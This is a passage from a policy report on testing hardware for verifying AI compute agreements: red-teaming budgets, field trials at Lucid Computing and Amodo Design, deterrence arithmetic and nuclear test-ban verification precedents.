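| Work | Who attacked it | Budget | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-response device for AI chips | Its builders | Not published | Effective, according to the builders |
| *Fides* simulation | Its developers | Not published | Simple attacks on a rewritten version of one re-run check |
| Lucid Computing's testbed | The institute hosting it | Not published | None yet; the project lasts 18 months |
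| Any tests funded by Longview | Not named | Part of $2 million to $10 million | None |

A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, presented the tamper-response device, which destroys a chip when a sensor detects tampering. The builders report that it prevents access to sensitive parts once the sensor is triggered, and they also suggest fitting it at the factory to protect chips during shipping. A capable attacker would try to avoid triggering the sensor, so the sensor would need a separate test against such attempts, preferably by someone other than the builders.

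No one seems to have published an independent attack on a complete verification device. Some attacks may have happened privately, because Longview's grants are confidential and governments don't announce such work. A developer choosing an enclosure today therefore has almost no public results to compare. The existing grants could not have paid for a state-level test, since Longview's maximum budget is about 1% of the budget the RAND report assigns to a top-level attacker.

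### Who could run a state-level test

In his case for British funding, Milton accepts that early development can happen in public but says red-teaming needs people with experience of nation-state attack and defense. For Britain, he suggests the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). IFP wants US intelligence agencies and other top operators to attack a pilot data center, and Baker and colleagues also suggest involving intelligence agencies.

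A nonprofit would struggle to hire such people. They usually learn their trade on classified work and must keep it secret after they leave, so they may be unable to use or explain the most relevant methods. They can also earn more at a security or AI company. A single hire would lack the colleagues, tools and laboratory that made the work possible, and the skills of anyone who left five years ago may be out of date.

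Advice is easier to obtain than testing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a privately produced report, drew on 12 months of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former operatives who had run state hacking campaigns, and found severe weaknesses in the security of American AI development. A verification project could have its design reviewed on paper in the same way, for little more than the cost of interviews and travel. The review would not show whether the enclosure could withstand an attack, and the project might not be able to publish all the advice, since even the public copy of *America's Superintelligence Project* is marked "Redacted".

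Intelligence services don't have all the necessary skills either. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), which draws on interviews with practitioners, concludes that most of the critical expertise for an AI-related security crisis is outside government. It covers much more than hardware attacks, but its conclusion may apply to them too, because a team that can open a sealed module may know little about how a GPU cluster trains a model. A convincing test would need specialists in both.

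Milton proposes combining them in stages. AISI would first review existing pilots, including the one his own company is building, and might try to disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model. This stage needs no physical laboratory, and he says AISI could do it without funding any outside group. Later, AISI would host joint tests with companies and other governments. His company would benefit from an official review, but the first stage would still be cheap and informative.

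A philanthropist can pay for devices, travel and a place to work, but only a government can assign its own specialists to test prototypes. A verification team has no obvious way to apply for their help.

### When the results are secret

An intelligence agency would probably classify its findings from testing a prototype, because a detailed report would reveal its methods. Other governments would then have to rely on the agency's word. They would have good reason to doubt it, because an agency that found a flaw in a device a rival relied on could gain by calling the device secure and exploiting the flaw.

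IFP concedes that other governments might trust verification technology less if the US government helps develop it. It would like several governments to take part, or at least to see the work, but it considers speed more important than international support at this stage. That is reasonable for a first prototype, but it would be harder to defend for a final test, whose main purpose is to persuade a rival.

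Even friendly governments limit how far they rely on each other's tests. Countries in the Common Criteria arrangement generally accept each other's certificates only at the lower assurance levels, and China is not a member. For tampering during chip manufacture, Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral authorities whose results several countries could audit. A neutral authority could run a contest or check a certificate, but it would have trouble recruiting attackers as good as those of the United States or China, because such people would come from one of those two countries.

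Secrecy matters less if each government tests for itself. Suppose the United States installed its own network taps in a Chinese data center. American specialists could test whether China could fool the taps, Chinese specialists could test whether the taps could leak Chinese secrets, and both could keep their findings to themselves. Neither government would have to believe the other's report. This fits Cankaya's design, in which each side relies only on its own devices. A FlexHEG processor that both sides must trust poses a harder problem, because either government could reject it on secret grounds, and the other couldn't tell a real flaw from a bargaining tactic. Countries without strong agencies would have to trust an ally under either design.

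The builders also need to know why their device failed, but a small company without security clearance might learn only that it did, and so be unable to repair it. Yet publishing a flaw that nobody could fix in devices already installed would reveal it to every potential cheater. One compromise would be to publish the testers' budget, the time they took and the outcome, and give the technical details only to the builders. A rival state would find this less satisfactory than funders would.

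IFP proposes a mock agreement in which teams try to cheat one another, but says it would be virtually impossible for this contest to match what top state attackers might do under a real treaty. It says the contest would be better than developing devices with no attackers and could not replace thorough testing by intelligence services.

### Whether a device has to withstand a state

Longview argues that a device doesn't have to be unbreakable, because a good chance of exposure would deter covert adversaries and probably nothing would stop overt ones. Longview also expects other measures to help, such as inspections, cameras, rules against moving chips or taking them offline, and diplomatic consequences for suspected tampering.

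A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a state must cheat for 12 months to gain anything, and inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering it each month. If the monthly chances are independent, the state escapes detection for the whole year with probability 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or 28%, so the inspectors catch it 72% of the time.

A state caught partway through gains nothing and suffers the loss. The basic condition for deterrence therefore changes from *p* × *C* > *G* to *p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, where *p* is now the chance of discovery over the whole year.

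| Chance of discovery each month | Chance over 12 months | Loss needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 7.8 times the gain |
| 5% | 46% | 1.2 times the gain |
| 10% | 72% | 0.4 times the gain |
| 20% | 93% | 0.07 times the gain |

Mediocre inspections are enough to deter cheating if they recur and a government would lose a lot by being caught. The gain from cheating is uncertain. A government that expected a secret lead in AI to decide a war might value that lead at ten times the loss from being caught, and deterring it would then take a monthly detection risk of about 18%.

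The calculation assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of catching the state. But a state that has learned how to defeat the detector itself will pass all 12 inspections. If there is a 30% chance that it has such a method, the probability of catching it within a year falls from 72% to 50%. That probability rises to 64% after two years but cannot exceed 70% with any number of inspections.

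Even this is too favorable to the inspectors, because the state knows whether it has a working method. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya accepts that a state could rehearse in secret on replicas and use only attacks that had proved reliable. States without such an attack would be deterred, so the inspectors' chance of catching the states that did cheat could be close to zero. More frequent inspections wouldn't help, but attack tests would, because they find such methods while the builders can still fix the weaknesses.

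Cankaya replies that even after secret rehearsal, an attacker would have to get past every layer of defense at each attempt. It would also have to make the monitoring devices produce believable records, since silence would raise an alarm, and those records would have to survive later audits with better software. Rehearsal also gives less assurance than it seems to. After 100 rehearsals without a failure, a state could be only 95% confident that its failure rate was below 3%. A 3% monthly failure rate would mean a 31% chance of exposure over a year. To be equally confident of keeping the yearly risk under 5%, the state would need about 700 flawless rehearsals on accurate replicas. That may be feasible for a software attack, but would be much harder for one that involves opening enclosures.

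Additional detectors help only if they fail for different reasons. If a state has a 30% chance of defeating each of two unrelated devices, it has a 9% chance of defeating both. If the same flaw defeats both devices, the chance stays at 30%. Cankaya therefore wants independently sourced parts that have little code in common. Baker and colleagues call their six approaches "largely independent". A flaw in a chip would not affect the approaches that rely on people, but a state that can silence its engineers can weaken both the whistleblower program and the interviews.

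O'Gara and colleagues suggest making attacks lose their value over time. Operators replace AI chips every two or three years, so a state would have to start again if each generation fixed the last one's flaws. Varied designs would limit how many chips a single attack could reach. Both measures would add to the testers' work, since every generation and design would need its own test.

If the aim is to deter covert cheating, trials should judge testers on whether they leave traces. Testers might alter 20 of 40 enclosures and ask inspectors to pick them out. Suppose the inspectors found half of the altered enclosures and wrongly flagged none of the others. If a state then altered 1,000 of the 10,000 enclosures in a data center, inspectors who examined 50 at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one altered enclosure. A funder could afford such a trial, and the two governments could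 run it together without sharing their best methods. The result would apply only to attackers no more skilled than the testers.

Deterrence does less to protect some of the other devices that Longview wanted, such as chips that slow down without a valid license. Once a smuggled chip reaches a country that doesn't enforce the rules, its owner may have little to fear from exposure. The license lock then has to resist attack, or at least cost more to break than the chip is worth to a smuggler. To check this, testers would have to measure the cost of unlocking the first chip and the hundredth.

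## Trials in working data centers

Testers can attack a device on a bench, but a field trial needs an operator willing to let outsiders attach equipment to machines in use. The operator takes most of the risk and gains little if the device works, so operators are hard to recruit. By summer 2026, two companies had started three projects of this general kind, one of which had an operator running live workloads.

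### What a live site adds

A verification device first has to fit in the data center's racks. According to AMD's *Data Center Design Guide*, racks for its 72-GPU systems need reinforced floors and may not match the standard 19-inch width. Installers have to arrange power cables, cooling pipes and large amounts of optical fiber in the same space so that air can still flow. A tamper-evident enclosure around a liquid-cooled tray would need openings for the pipes, and technicians would have to reach the connections without setting off the alarm. A team working on a lab bench can avoid this problem by using an air-cooled server.

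Repairs complicate a trial because technicians replace failed parts at any hour, and after each repair someone has to reseal the enclosure and record why it was open. The server's maker may also refuse warranty repairs on a machine that an outsider has modified. A trial may therefore need the maker's agreement as well as the operator's, unless the operator is willing to lose the warranty on those machines.

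Planned downtime is fairly cheap. If installing a module in each server took it out of use for two hours, a site with 100,000 GPUs would lose 200,000 GPU-hours, worth about $500,000 at $2.50 an hour. Unplanned downtime is the greater worry because the GPUs in a large training run work in step. One faulty module could idle all 16,000 GPUs in a run the size of Meta's, costing $40,000 an hour.

Workloads are more mixed in a working data center than in bench tests, where testers can run a known training job and then a known inference job. On a shared cluster, one researcher may fine-tune a model for 20 minutes between batches of inference requests while another debugs undeclared code. Both activities are harmless, but either may look like a violation.

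Confidentiality causes more trouble than the other difficulties because two security goals conflict. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing a network tap just inside the data center, after the operator has decrypted incoming traffic. An operator who wanted the best protection against theft would also encrypt traffic inside the building. The tap could then hash only encrypted data, and the operator would have to keep the decryption keys for a later check. About 40 participants at a Berkeley workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute discussed possible conflicts between taps and the strictest security requirements for encrypted traffic, along with workarounds, according to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*.

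The operator would also have to store all the data the tap hashes for as long as the agreement required. Cankaya and colleagues note that sending a chatbot's reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token. A site sending a million tokens a second would therefore store at least 17 terabytes a day. The disks are affordable, but the records would include customers' conversations, which the operator may have promised to delete.

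### The projects under way

| Project | What it tests | Scale | Live workloads | Who pays | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid Computing's European testbed | Where chips are, how the host uses them and which model they run | 16 H100s in two servers | Yes | Not published | Starting an 18-month project in the summer |
| Amodo Design's pilot | Recomputation, using network taps | A rack of H200s | Not stated | Not published | Under construction in the summer |
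| Lucid Computing's Sunnyvale space | Whatever visiting researchers bring | One cabinet, GPUs not guaranteed | None of its own | Free to researchers | Open to applications in April |

**The European testbed** is inside a government-funded research institute that runs clusters for domestic workloads. Lucid Computing names neither the institute nor the payer, and government funding for the institute does not mean that a government is paying for the trial. The system works in four steps:

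1. An FPGA module starts before the rest of the server and checks the other components' firmware. It also gives the server a fixed identity and signs its power readings. It fits the management slot, off the main data path.
2. The server's ordinary processors and its GPUs attest to the software they are running and the model they have loaded.
3. A programmable network card and a second device limit and measure the server's traffic, without keeping its contents.
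4. Another computer in the cluster compares all this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs. It then issues a receipt linked to the previous one, so that nobody can quietly remove a receipt from the series.

The idea is that an operator hiding a training run would have to falsify the power readings, the traffic measurements and the attestation so that they all agreed.

The institute's staff will attack the system, following a test plan that they write and Lucid does not see in advance. The attacks will include forged attestations, false power readings, hidden network routes, and attempts on the server's debugging port, the memory chip that holds its firmware, and the hardware itself. Lucid and the institute agreed to settle the rules for publication before testing begins, and to publish failures too. These terms are stricter than a builder usually accepts, and they keep Lucid from steering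 the testers.

Lucid also plans to build recomputation prototypes that testers can attack in its partners' clusters. Within 18 months, it wants to take components that Amodo's SitRep graded "not started" or "not on track" through red-teaming. That would be about February 2028, counting from August 2026.

**Amodo's pilot** uses DiFR to check re-runs of work that network taps recorded on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives neither the number of chips nor the source of funding. H200s usually come eight to a server, so a rack probably holds a few dozen at most. Amodo's general support from the 2024 round could have covered some of the cost.

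Milton places the pilot in Sheffield. Amodo Design says in *AI Verification*, a recruitment notice for its Sheffield and London offices, that it is running prototypes of full verification systems, so the H200 rack may not be the only one. Amodo does not mention an outside operator or anyone using the rack for other work. Unless the pilot has both, it is a testbed. It is still useful because taps and re-running have mostly been studied separately, and Amodo would learn whether the tap's records are complete enough for the re-run to use.

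**The Sunnyvale space** is a cabinet in a working California data center, which Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* offers free to researchers who agree to publish what they learn. It has a fiber link to Lucid's own research equipment and room for instruments. It suits tests of power meters, cable inspections and audit procedures. Researchers also get experience of access controls and maintenance windows, the short periods when an operator permits work on its systems, and a policy researcher who has never seen a data center could learn a lot there in a week. Lucid says the space is unsuitable for measuring how a large training job looks from outside, because it lacks the fast links that join GPUs in such a job.

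Several other groups are at an earlier stage. The Hardware AI Governance Lab at Oxford, where Cankaya worked on the tap design, plans to turn governance ideas into hardware designs and then early feasibility prototypes. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version of their tap in a few months, and that the parts would cost comparatively little. Four engineers for four months would cost about $270,000, less than any company received in the 2024 round. Participants at the Berkeley workshop became more interested in small demonstrations once they realized that off-the-shelf parts could come close to those a treaty would need. The MIRI design is further from a trial because Cankaya wants critics to attack it "on the drawing board" before anyone attacks it in a laboratory.

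Amodo and Lucid described their pilots around the end of July 2026, but neither reported results. Amodo wrote that Lucid was already operating its testbed, while Lucid wrote about getting the project started. The installation had probably begun by then, but the attacks probably had not.

### What the hardware costs

IFP calls access to advanced AI hardware a major bottleneck for prototyping. The table compares the cost of hardware at several scales with the $4.1 million that funders gave in the 2024 FlexHEG round. It uses an assumed price of $300,000 for a server with eight GPUs, which is within IFP's price range.

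| Scale | GPUs | Servers | Price of servers | Compared with the 2024 round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid's European testbed | 16 | 2 | $0.6 million | 15% |
| Everything the 2024 round could have bought | 104 | 13 | $3.9 million | 95% |
| A 1-megawatt cluster | about 700 | 88 | $26 million | 6 times |
| A large AI data center | 100,000 | 12,500 | $3.75 billion | 915 times |

Lucid's testbed has one GPU for every 6,250 in the large data center. The table includes a megawatt row because IFP proposes a contest in which each team would run real workloads on a cluster below that size. The price in that row is consistent with IFP's "tens of millions" for a prototyping cluster. IFP wants AI companies and cloud providers to donate the equipment for shared testbeds. This is sensible because no philanthropist in this field has spent $26 million on such equipment.

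Testbed researchers who plan to drill into servers and overwrite their firmware must own the machines or have an owner who is willing to lose them. Renting GPUs by the hour doesn't help, because cloud customers can't open the machines. In a field trial, the operator already owns the servers and keeps using them, so the project pays mainly for devices and staff. If Lucid assigned five people to its testbed and the host assigned three, salaries of $200,000 a year each would total $2.4 million over 18 months, four times the price of the two servers.

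The devices may cost even less. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that tapping a data center's links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's upfront cost. For the large data center in the table, that would be under $375,000, counting only its servers. A funder could afford to tap the outside links of a very large site today if its owner agreed. Tapping the much heavier traffic between the machines is harder, and Cankaya expects operators would have to phase it in.

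### What a convincing trial would measure

Governments and operators would want a trial to measure how often a verification mechanism catches cheating, how often it raises false alarms, how much it slows the data center's work, what it costs per chip and how much information it leaks. Some of these can be measured on a small cluster, but others require thousands of GPUs.

Trials of detection can start small. Testers stage violations, such as a hidden training job, and count how many the system catches. If it caught all 20 of 20, they could be 95% confident that it would catch at least 86% of similar attempts. Showing a detection rate of at least 95% at the same confidence would take 59 catches in a row. Lucid's testers could stage 59 attempts in 18 months by running less than one a week. But they have seven kinds of attack to try, which leaves about eight attempts at each, and catching all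 eight would only show a detection rate of at least 69% for that kind. The results would also be weak evidence about methods the testers hadn't thought of.

A small trial cannot show that false alarms would be rare enough for a large site. Two servers running for 18 months provide three server-years of data. If they produced no false alarms, testers could be 95% confident only that the rate was below one per server per year. A site with 12,500 servers could still have up to 34 false alarms a day, each needing an inspector. To show with the same confidence that such a site would have fewer than one a week, a trial would need about 720 server-years without a false alarm, or 480 servers for 18 months. Those servers would cost $144 million to buy, so the only realistic way to run such a trial is to borrow part of a big operator's cluster. Dummy servers with heaters in place of GPUs could supply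 some of the hours cheaply and would show how an enclosure's sensors respond to heat and vibration, but they would not reproduce human errors, such as a tired technician opening the wrong enclosure.

A small trial can greatly understate how much verification devices slow down training. Testers who run the same job with and without the devices on two servers may find almost no difference. Suppose that each device pauses its server for one second a day. A job on two servers would lose at most two seconds. In a training run across 12,500 servers, every machine waits for the slowest, so pauses at different moments could delay the run by up to 12,500 seconds a day, or 14%. That would be several times the slowdown developers are likely to accept.

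The cost per chip should include installation, inspection visits and repairs as well as the device. Cankaya's ideal of under 1% of the monitored hardware's cost would allow less than $3,000 for a $300,000 eight-GPU server, or $375 per GPU. An engineer's visit to reseal an enclosure could use up much of that.

To measure leakage, testers have to act as a dishonest verifier trying to get secrets out through the monitoring equipment. They could plant a secret in the cluster and measure how much of it they recover. The acceptable leak rate depends on the size of the secret. At 1,000 bits a second, a model with a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak, but a 10-kilobyte description of how to train it would take 80 seconds. Showing only that the weights were safe would not reassure a developer whose main advantage is a training method.

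Lucid Computing has published four acceptance targets, which cover only part of this list:

| Measure | Lucid's published target |
|---|---|
| Detection | Detect an unauthorized move of GPUs and traffic above an approved limit; no success rate given |
| False alarms | None |
| Slowdown | None |
| Cost per chip | None, though Lucid wants to learn what each combination of tools costs |
| Information leaked | None, though Lucid expects to measure and limit hidden signals |
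| Accuracy of estimates of computing from power use | Error of no more than 10% on H100 benchmarks |
| Repairs | Fix every High and Critical flaw found in the test cycle |

The power target is stricter than it looks on 16 GPUs, but on 100,000 it leaves more room for hidden work than it seems to. If an operator learned to keep the estimate 10% too low at the larger site, it could hide the work of 10,000 GPUs, enough to repeat Meta's Llama 3 training run in about 86 days. Random errors would average out over a few months and only a steady bias would help a cheater, so a trial should report bias separately from random error.

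The repair target is easier to meet if the testers find little. It also depends on how severity is rated. Version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System was designed for ordinary computer security, where the attacker is usually far away, and a flaw that gives complete control of a device but requires physical access can score 6.8, or Medium. Here the owner of the data center is the suspected attacker and can touch every machine, so a Medium flaw could defeat the whole system. Lucid doesn't say which scale the institute will use, and the institute could instead rate flaws by what the owner could do with them.

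These are gaps in the published targets, and the trial may well measure more than Lucid has promised. False alarms and slowdown would be easy to record, since the workloads are already running. Publishing the raw counts would let other researchers do the scaling calculations.

### How far the pilots close the gap

By August 2026, at least one field trial had funding. Lucid's testbed has a host, live workloads, a fixed term and paid testers. The trial is public but its host and payer are anonymous, so absence from public grant records is weaker evidence that field trials are unfunded than it seemed.

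Nobody has announced a trial large enough to give operators the numbers they would ask for first. Neither Lucid nor Amodo names a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, as a host. A research institute probably tolerates interruptions better than a company with paying customers. Its jobs are likely to be smaller and more varied, which makes them a hard test of telling legitimate work from cheating but leaves out the enormous synchronized runs that would matter most to an agreement. H100 and H200 servers usually use air cooling, so the two pilots will probably provide little information about enclosures around liquid-cooled racks. IFP expects that testbeds and prizes will not necessarily show how the components work together in a data center at acceptable cost, so it also proposes a complete verifiable data center.

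Lucid acknowledges that 16 GPUs are not a frontier cluster and that scaling to 100,000 is an unsolved problem. It considers the hardest parts to be placing so many devices in the path of the traffic and making sure that installers put them all in correctly. It can't verify computing on machines without its devices, and it says that the testbed will not produce a system fit for a treaty.

The red team's strength is harder to judge. The institute's staff know the building, the network and the people who hold the keys, as a cheating operator would, so they are better stand-ins for a prover than a security company on a two-week visit. But Lucid has not published the team's size, budget or experience, so a failed attack would not show that a state-level attacker would fail. Although the institute has agreed to report bad results, it may be reluctant to publish a weakness that exposes the rest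 of its cluster.

Both pilots also lack a verifier whose interests oppose the host's. Two institutes in friendly countries could test such an arrangement cheaply by hosting each other's devices for a year. Each would have secrets to protect and a reason to check the other's repair logs. They would learn how long an unannounced inspector waits at the gate, and whether a night-shift technician with a failed server calls the other institute before opening the enclosure.

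## Who paid for nuclear verification research

Advocates of public money for AI verification often point to nuclear arms control. Amodo Design cites the American Project Vela and the US-Soviet Joint Verification Experiment as models, and Milton adds the mock weapons inspections that Britain held at its own sensitive sites. Governments paid for nearly all of this work, after treaty talks had begun or a treaty had been signed. One exception is a set of seismic stations that an American nonprofit placed near the main Soviet test site in 1986.

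| Case | Who paid | Recorded cost | Product | Treaty position when the money came | Did the rival state take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vela, from 1959 | US Defense Department | $202 million on seismology before 1970 | Seismic stations, detection research, satellites | Talks under way for ten months | Agreed to joint research, but set off no explosions for it |
| British mock inspections, 1988 to 1990 | Presumably the British government | None found | Practice at protecting secrets during an inspection | Probably during talks on chemical weapons | Apparently not |
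| Seismic stations in Kazakhstan, 1986 | Natural Resources Defense Council, a US nonprofit | None found | Three temporary stations | US government opposed a total test ban | Yes, through the Soviet Academy of Sciences |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Both governments | About $12 million for one hole, from memory | Measurements of one explosion in each country | Two treaties signed but not ratified | Yes, at both sites |

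### Project Vela

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in October 1958. Explosions in the air were fairly easy to detect, but an underground explosion could look like an earthquake. That summer, experts from both sides had recommended a world network of 160 to 170 land stations, although they had data from only one underground nuclear test. New American tests then suggested that the network could reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons (the force of 20,000 tons of TNT), rather than the 5 kilotons the experts had thought.

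In March 1959 a US government panel under Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, and another $12 million a year for two years on research explosions. Until then, American seismology had received about $0.7 million a year in national support, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). The government spent the recommended amount on seismology, a 26-fold increase. US prices have risen about elevenfold since then, so $18 million a year would be roughly $200 million a year today. One year of that funding would be ten times Milton's highest estimate of what the world has ever spent on AI verification.

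The Defense Department started Vela on September 2, 1959, through the agency now called DARPA. Bates (1961), in *Vela Uniform*, put the cost of its underground detection program at $10 million in the first fiscal year. President Eisenhower announced a large expansion in May 1960 to support the talks, and spending rose to a rate of $66 million a year. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives $202 million for all seismology before 1970, or about $20 million a year. The $66 million rate probably included research explosions or did not last.

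The money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismograph stations, most of them outside the United States. Researchers also found that lowering seismometers into deep boreholes made signals five to ten times clearer against the background. The program also developed satellites to detect nuclear explosions and launched the first pair in 1963, according to *Vela*, DARPA's own history.

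Some of the money went to testing ways to cheat. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, had calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Berkner's panel thought a factor of ten was more likely. Vela's project to test this stopped for a time because it ran out of funds. When it resumed in 1962, its managers planned a cavity for a 100-ton explosion, costing $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to build the cavity. Richards and Zavales take this as a sign that cheating this way would be hard to do, let alone keep secret. AI verification has no comparable budget to test how hard a proposed method of cheating would be.

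Soviet diplomats were angry that a country serious about an agreement would pay people to find ways around it. They were also suspicious of the research explosions. In March 1960 the Soviet Union agreed to joint research, but by June its chief negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, said it would set off no underground explosions of its own. He still demanded free access to the American ones, including the devices themselves, as the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *Atom Ban Talks* (1960). In July he threatened to resume Soviet weapons tests if the American explosions went ahead, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Bid To Halt Underground Blasts In U.S*. The United States carried out the chemical explosions but postponed the nuclear ones indefinitely, because the two sides had not agreed on safeguards against using them to develop weapons.

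Vela's early results narrowed the dispute. American scientists had thought that about 100 shallow earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union were strong enough to be mistaken for a 20-kiloton test, and better data cut the estimate to about 40. The United States reduced its demand for inspections on Soviet territory from as many as 20 a year to between 8 and 10. Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but governments did not agree on the text of a complete ban until 1996.

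Funding for the research was unstable. ARPA, as DARPA was then called, cut its seismic research budget from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, then raised it to $18 million by 1982. In the 1990s Congress moved university funding to a new Air Force program, which had budget trouble every year. The National Research Council reports that many leading seismologists chose not to take part. A field with 15 full-time engineers would suffer more from this instability than seismology did, because seismologists could also work on earthquakes.

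### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. A companion treaty in 1976 covered explosions for purposes such as excavation. Both governments said they were complying, but the US Senate had still not approved either treaty in the mid-1980s, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

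The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismic measurements with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and they calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens. At a summit in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to try each other's methods on one explosion in each country. The administration said it hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988).

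The experiment took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan that September. The first explosion came only eight months after the summit, but preparation had been going on for years. The United States had already tried CORRTEX at its own site, and both governments had test sites and trained staff.

Troy Wade, a senior Energy Department official, described the cost in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2007). Soviet drillers could not make the hole for the cable straight enough, so the Americans flew in their own rig, pipe and crew on what he remembered as about five of the largest US military transport planes. Wade had expected a special fund, but colleagues elsewhere in the government told him to "Go drill the hole and pay for it." He thought the job cost around $12 million including the flights, or more than $30 million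 at today's prices. This is one man's recollection 16 years later, and it covers only part of the American costs. Even so, if Milton is right, that one hole probably cost more than everyone has spent on AI verification so far.

Wade also described a procedure from the 1976 treaty that is relevant to network taps. The visiting side would send two sets of measuring equipment, and the host could take the equipment apart to inspect it and choose which set the visitors used. A visitor who hid a sensor in one set would risk having it found. The two countries spent heavily preparing this equipment but never used it. The procedure would give less protection with modern electronics if Cankaya is right that an inspector can miss a flaw planted inside a chip.

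The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the scientists who took part with the confidence-building steps that made ratification possible in 1990. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) are more critical, arguing that seismic stations inside the Soviet Union could have measured explosions about as accurately, and that some US officials liked CORRTEX because it could not detect secret tests and so could not support a total ban. Their account has its own bias, since van der Vink worked for a seismology consortium and Paine for the nonprofit that had put stations in Kazakhstan. But the Nevada result weakens the case for CORRTEX. Press reports put the CORRTEX reading at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have been an American violation, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140. The difference was within CORRTEX's stated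 error of 30%.

If van der Vink and Paine are right, the government paid for a method partly because it would not lead to stricter rules. Similarly, an agency or company that opposes limits on AI training might fund attestation for exported chips but not recomputation.

### Britain's mock inspections

Milton writes that in 1988 and 1990 the UK ran a series of mock weapons inspections on its own sensitive sites to test whether it could prove compliance without giving away confidential information. He cites no source and mentions neither a cost nor a result. The dates and purpose fit the practice inspections Britain held during negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. If he means those inspections, this precedent isn't a nuclear one.

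This kind of exercise may still be the easiest to copy, because a country can hold one without a rival's permission. A government could send its own officials into a publicly funded data center, ask them to check a claim about what the chips were doing, and then see how many secrets they had learned. Milton suggests Britain's Isambard supercomputer as a possible site. Ten people working for a month would cost about $170,000 at $200,000 a year each, not counting the host's time. The host would learn what it needed to hide, but not whether a foreign inspector would accept the access that remained.

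### The private stations in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and together they installed three temporary seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had stopped testing the previous August and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States did the same, but the Reagan administration refused. The private money therefore came when one of the two governments did not want the treaty that the research would support.

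In 1979 the US government had proposed an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and Soviet negotiators accepted a few months later. By then the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and new American controls on technology exports ruled out sending the seismograph. The United States now restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so an American team trying to put a verification server in a Chinese data center could face the same obstacle.

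In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey continue the NRDC's work with 12 stations. The White House rejected the idea, even as its officials complained that seismologists had no data from Soviet territory. But once the NRDC had shown that the Soviet Union would admit foreign instruments, a consortium of American universities negotiated its own agreement, and in April 1988 it set up a joint program with the Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy. When van der Vink and Paine wrote, the program had 11 stations operating and 7 more on the way.

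The larger program followed the NRDC's private stations by less than two years. Gorbachev's wish for better relations probably explains much of that speed, and an AI funder could not count on a similar change in Beijing or Washington. Still, the case shows that a philanthropist can do things a government won't. The NRDC needed only a few instruments and a Soviet partner, so it did not have to match Vela's budget.

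Unofficial contacts had also produced a design a generation earlier. At a 1962 meeting of Pugwash, a conference for scientists from both blocs, three Americans and three Soviets proposed placing sealed stations on each side's territory to record tremors automatically. The Soviet government took up the idea but would accept only three of these "black boxes". The United States thought seven might be enough, and the talks ended without agreement.

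### What carries over to AI

Vela supports the claim that verification research takes a long time. Seismologists needed most of a decade of generous funding to reach the standard the United States had set in 1963. Retrofits for data centers could be quicker, since engineers can buy many of the parts. But if negotiations start before the devices work, diplomats may leave out whatever nobody can yet check, as they left out underground tests in 1963.

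Governments were the only buyers of nuclear verification technology, such as seismic arrays for detecting Soviet tests, and AI devices built to satisfy a rival state are in much the same position. Milton hopes that verification tools will also sell to customers who want proof that they are getting the AI model they paid for. Such sales would give the AI field income that Vela's contractors lacked, though only for the easier versions of these tools.

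Joint trials matter because rivals don't readily believe each other's data. *Science and politics in early nuclear test ban negotiations* (Barth 1998) describes how Soviet and American scientists in the late 1950s disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and how to interpret measurements. Soviet delegates refused to consider results from the October 1958 tests because the Americans had used different seismometers from the ones both sides had specified. China could likewise refuse to consider results from a network tap that an American team had tested alone in California. Agreeing on the equipment and the test plan beforehand would cost little and might keep a whole trial's results from being rejected.

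The timing of Vela's funding weakens it as a precedent for a program of that size today, because advocates are asking a government to pay earlier than the US government did. Vela's funding began ten months after the nuclear talks opened, and its largest increase was meant to support them. The United States and China now have a dialogue on AI, which IFP wants them to use to prepare verification measures, but they have not announced negotiations on a treaty that would need such measures.

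### Where AI differs

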